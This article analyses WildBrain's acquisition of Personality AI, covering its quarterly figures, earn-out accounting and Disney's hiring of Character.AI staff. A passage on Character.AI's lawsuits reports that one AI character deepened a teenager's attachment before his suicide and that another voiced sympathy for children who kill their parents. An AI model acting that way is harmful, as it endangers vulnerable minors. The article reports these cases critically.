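WildBrain (2026) opened its July to September results, published on 12 November, with Strawberry Shortcake, citing two new series on the WildBrain Network and more licensing partners. Its annual results in late September had opened with the Peanuts sale, the repaid debt and the exit from television, as the company turned its attention to the businesses it had kept (WildBrain, 2026). Personality AI was a much smaller matter. Quartr's *WildBrain Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) includes no new customers, products, revenue or costs for the startup, and no answer to an analyst about it. WildBrain may still have discussed it, since Quartr's software reduces a call, a report and a set of slides to about a page and could easily leave out a business with 11 staff.

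### A quarter with 38 days of Personality AI

Both sets of results came too early to show much about the startup. WildBrain's September results covered the financial year to 30 June, which ended 55 days before the purchase, so they included no revenue from Personality AI. When a company buys another after its financial year ends but before it publishes its accounts, international accounting rules require only a note about the purchase.

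The next quarter ran from 1 July to 30 September. A buyer counts a new subsidiary's revenue only from the day it takes control, so WildBrain could include Personality AI's revenue for 38 of the quarter's 92 days. WildBrain's figures therefore excluded anything the startup earned from Amazon in July. If Personality AI brought in US$3 million a year, which is only a guess, those 38 days would have added about C$430,000, less than 1% of WildBrain's revenue for the quarter. In those weeks, WildBrain probably also recorded some of the lawyers' and advisers' fees for the purchase, which a buyer must treat as an immediate expense.

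Quartr gives these figures for the businesses WildBrain has kept:

| C$ million | July–September 2026 | July–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 58.3 | about 58 |
| Left after direct costs | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| Adjusted EBITDA (shareholders' part) | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Net finance costs | 0.5 | 31.4 |
| Net loss | 6.7 | 39.6 |
| Cash from operations | −13.9 | 14.1 |

The net loss shrank by C$32.9 million, of which lower finance costs accounted for C$30.9 million. About half of the fall in finance costs came about because the year-earlier figure included a one-off C$16.0 million loss, recorded when WildBrain changed the terms of its loans. Much of the rest presumably reflects the debt it has since repaid. The business itself did worse than a year earlier, with adjusted EBITDA falling by half as WildBrain did a higher proportion of low-margin studio work and spent money on promoting its brands.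 Operations used nearly as much cash in those three months as WildBrain had paid for Personality AI at closing.

WildBrain nevertheless reaffirmed its fiscal 2027 guidance of C$270 million to C$295 million in revenue and C$28 million to C$32 million in adjusted EBITDA. The midpoints are about 15% and 44% higher than the previous year's figures. After the weak start, the company needs another C$26 million to C$30 million of adjusted EBITDA in the remaining nine months to meet that guidance, or roughly C$9 million to C$10 million a quarter. It expects licensing and advertising to be strongest in October to December, and a studio's revenue can jump when it finishes a series, so one poor quarter doesn't put the target out of reach, though it leaves less room for another.

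WildBrain also planned to invest about C$30 million during the year. It expected this spending to make its free cash flow negative, meaning it would spend more cash on running and developing the business than it brought in. Free cash flow usually excludes the cost of buying other companies, so the C$15 million for Personality AI is probably on top of the C$30 million. WildBrain was also returning cash to shareholders. On 6 November WildBrain (2026) announced the final results of a substantial issuer bid, the Canadian term for a company's formal offer to buy back its own shares.

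WildBrain expects adjusted EBITDA to reach about C$60 million by fiscal 2029, roughly double the midpoint of this year's guidance. To supply a tenth of that C$30 million increase, Personality AI would need to earn C$3 million a year. At a 20% profit margin, that would require C$15 million in revenue, which is a lot for a unit with one named product.

WildBrain's next results are due on 11 February 2027. They will cover its first full quarter with Personality AI, which includes Christmas, when many children get new tablets.

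### Valuing a payment that may never fall due

WildBrain has to value the earn-out before anyone knows whether Personality AI will meet its revenue targets. Under IFRS 3, the international accounting standard on buying businesses, an earn-out is part of the purchase price, and the buyer records it at its fair value on the day of the deal. Fair value here is roughly what another company would charge to take over the promise to pay.

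An accountant can start by listing what might happen. Imagine a 10% chance that the sellers earn the full US$56 million, a 30% chance that they earn half of it and a 60% chance that they earn nothing. The expected payment is then:

(10% × 56) + (30% × 28) + (60% × 0) = US$14 million

Because the sellers must wait for their money, the accountant divides each expected payment by (1 + r)^t, where r is a yearly rate of return and t is the number of years until the payment. At a rate of 10%, with three equal payments after about 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 years, a dollar of earn-out is worth 79 cents on average. WildBrain would record a liability of about US$11 million, or C$15 million.

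These probabilities are invented, and a real valuation would probably be more elaborate. When a payment depends on reaching a threshold, valuers often simulate thousands of possible revenue outcomes and average what the buyer would owe in each. They also choose a discount rate that reflects how risky the revenue is.

Investors can use the recorded liability to estimate how much WildBrain expected to pay. On the same assumptions about timing and the rate, a liability of US$35 million would mean that WildBrain expected to pay about US$44 million, so it must have thought most of the targets were achievable. A liability of US$2 million would point to expected payments of US$2.5 million, less than 5% of the maximum. But the liability is based on an average, so it doesn't show the range of possible outcomes. A liability of US$11 million could reflect either a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum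 or a near-certainty of paying a quarter of it.

The accounts for July to September were the first that could include the purchase itself, rather than just mention it as an event after the reporting period. IFRS 3 requires a buyer to disclose the value of an earn-out, how the contract determines the payments and the range of possible amounts, unless the purchase is too small to matter to readers of the accounts. WildBrain would have a weak case for this exemption, because although the startup initially cost only 6% of WildBrain's market value, the earn-out alone could eventually cost C$77 million. Quartr's summary does not include a value for the earn-out.

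WildBrain must also revalue the earn-out at the end of each quarter and record any change in its profit or loss. If Amazon dropped Hey Peppa Pig, the sellers would probably earn less, so the liability would fall and WildBrain would record a gain, whereas orders for talking characters from thirty brand owners would raise the liability and produce a loss. Even when nothing changes at the startup, a liability of C$15 million grows by about C$1.5 million a year as the payments come closer, and it moves with the exchange rate because WildBrain owes the money in US dollars.

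WildBrain told investors that each character would become "a durable, licensable asset" (WildBrain), but Peppa belongs to Hasbro and can't go on WildBrain's balance sheet. WildBrain can record the startup's software and customer contracts as assets, then write them down over the years it expects to use them. It can't record a skilled team as a separate asset, so whatever it paid for the 11 staff becomes part of goodwill, the part of the price left over after a buyer has valued everything it can identify. WildBrain has up to a year from the purchase to settle these values, and must check every year whether the goodwill has lost value.

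### When a payment counts as pay

The accounting is different if a seller must keep working for the buyer in order to receive the money. If John Goscha, the founder, would automatically lose his part of the earn-out by resigning in 2028, that part would count as pay, even if the contract called it part of the purchase price. He would already have handed over the shares he sold, so a payment that also depends on his continued work must be at least partly for that work.

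When a contract is less clear, accountants look at its other terms. If a founder accepts an unusually low salary after the sale, some of the earn-out may be making up the difference. If investors who never worked at the startup get as much per share as the founder, the earn-out looks more like part of the purchase price.

The distinction affects WildBrain's claim that the purchase will add to EBITDA in fiscal 2027. An earn-out that counts as part of the purchase price goes into goodwill and doesn't reduce EBITDA, while one that counts as pay is an expense spread over the time the recipient has to stay. For example, if half of the hypothetical US$14 million went to people who had to stay until the end of 2029, WildBrain's staff costs would rise by about C$2.9 million a year. That is almost a tenth of the adjusted EBITDA it expects for the whole group, and could easily cancel out whatever a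 small unit earned. However, many companies exclude such payments from their adjusted figures, and WildBrain could do the same if its definition allows it.

In August WildBrain (2026) wrote that the agreement was meant to "align the interests" of Personality AI's managers with those of its shareholders. This suggests that the managers will get a good part of the earn-out. The earn-out rewards higher revenue, but WildBrain did not announce any requirement that the managers stay. If they are required to stay, a small liability in the accounts would be hard to interpret, because WildBrain might expect to pay little, or it might expect to pay a lot and be recording most of it gradually as wages.

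### Disney hires the staff of Character.AI

Disney's largest known spending on AI characters that autumn was on staff. Lang (2026), in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*, reported that Disney planned to spend roughly US$180 million over three years to pay and retain 66 recruits from Character.AI, a startup whose users make AI characters and talk with them. The figure came from bankruptcy filings that Business Insider found.

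Disney's budget works out at US$2.7 million for each recruit, or about US$900,000 a year. For each member of Personality AI's staff, WildBrain paid US$1 million in cash at closing, and the maximum price is US$6.4 million. These figures are not directly comparable, because Disney's budget seems to include ordinary pay, while WildBrain has to pay salaries on top of the purchase price. WildBrain also got a finished product and its customers. Disney's budget converts to about C$247 million, about three-quarters of the C$330 million at which Google Finance valued the whole of WildBrain on 22 September.

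Former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Anyone could publish a character for others to talk to by giving it a name, a picture and a short description. The service became very popular with teenagers. In August 2024 Google hired both founders and licensed the startup's technology, reportedly for US$2.7 billion. Character.AI continued under other managers.

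Two months later Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia argued that Character.AI had released a dangerous product to children without adequate protection. In December 2024 two families in Texas also sued. One complained that after a 17-year-old wrote about limits on his screen time, a character expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. More families sued in 2025. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

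In September 2025 Disney's lawyers demanded that Character.AI remove characters copied from Disney's films, objecting both to the copying and to harmful conversations with children. A year later Disney appointed Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first company-wide chief technology officer. He started at the beginning of October, ten days before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It filed under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets.

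The lawsuits may have helped to ruin Character.AI through legal costs and the loss of its youngest users, but the order of events doesn't prove it. By Lang's figures, the company had about 86 employees at the end of September, so Disney was hiring more than three quarters of them. Disney had cut about 1,000 jobs in April that year, hundreds more in July and some technology jobs in September. It evidently thought this team would be hard to assemble any other way.

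Disney separately offered US$20 million for some of Character.AI's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. Character.AI could still sell the same rights to others, and the offer had yet to go through the bankruptcy sale process. Google did something similar in 2024, when it hired people and took a licence without buying the company. Such deals let a large firm gain expertise without taking on most of the old liabilities, though Garcia's lawsuit shows that the firm may still be sued. WildBrain, by contrast, took on Personality AI's old liabilities along with its contracts.

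### Millions of characters or one

Character.AI's troubles are a poor guide to what will happen with Hey Peppa Pig, because the two products work differently. Character.AI is an open platform, where users invent the characters and the company usually sees them only after publication. Nobody could test each of the millions of characters, so the company had to rely on general filters, users' complaints and removing the worst cases. Users could also publish copies of famous characters without asking the owners, which is how Disney's characters ended up on the platform.

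Hasbro has only one talking Peppa Pig to approve. Unlike a teenager who publishes a vampire boyfriend character on an open platform, it also has a strong reason to be careful, because a scandal could hurt sales of all other Peppa products.

Adding a character to an open platform costs little, and people can find characters that no toy company would pay to develop, such as one for an obscure hobby or a language they want to practise. The platform's operator also learns quickly what users like. These advantages matter much less for four-year-olds, who are happy with characters they already know and can't judge whether a character made by a stranger is suitable.

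But an approved character can still give answers that nobody has read in advance if a language model composes them. Besides unsuitable sentences, Garcia's complaint described a boy who became deeply attached to a character and spent more and more time with it. An approved character carries the same danger, and Personality AI's time limits, if they work, are more relevant to it than Hasbro's approval of the script.

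Disney could use its new staff to build approved characters of its own, although a chief technology officer has plenty of other work for them, such as streaming and theme parks. If Disney does, WildBrain will have lost one of the largest possible clients for Personality AI. WildBrain's better prospects are owners of one or two popular characters, who can't spend US$60 million a year on engineers and might pay someone else to make a character talk.
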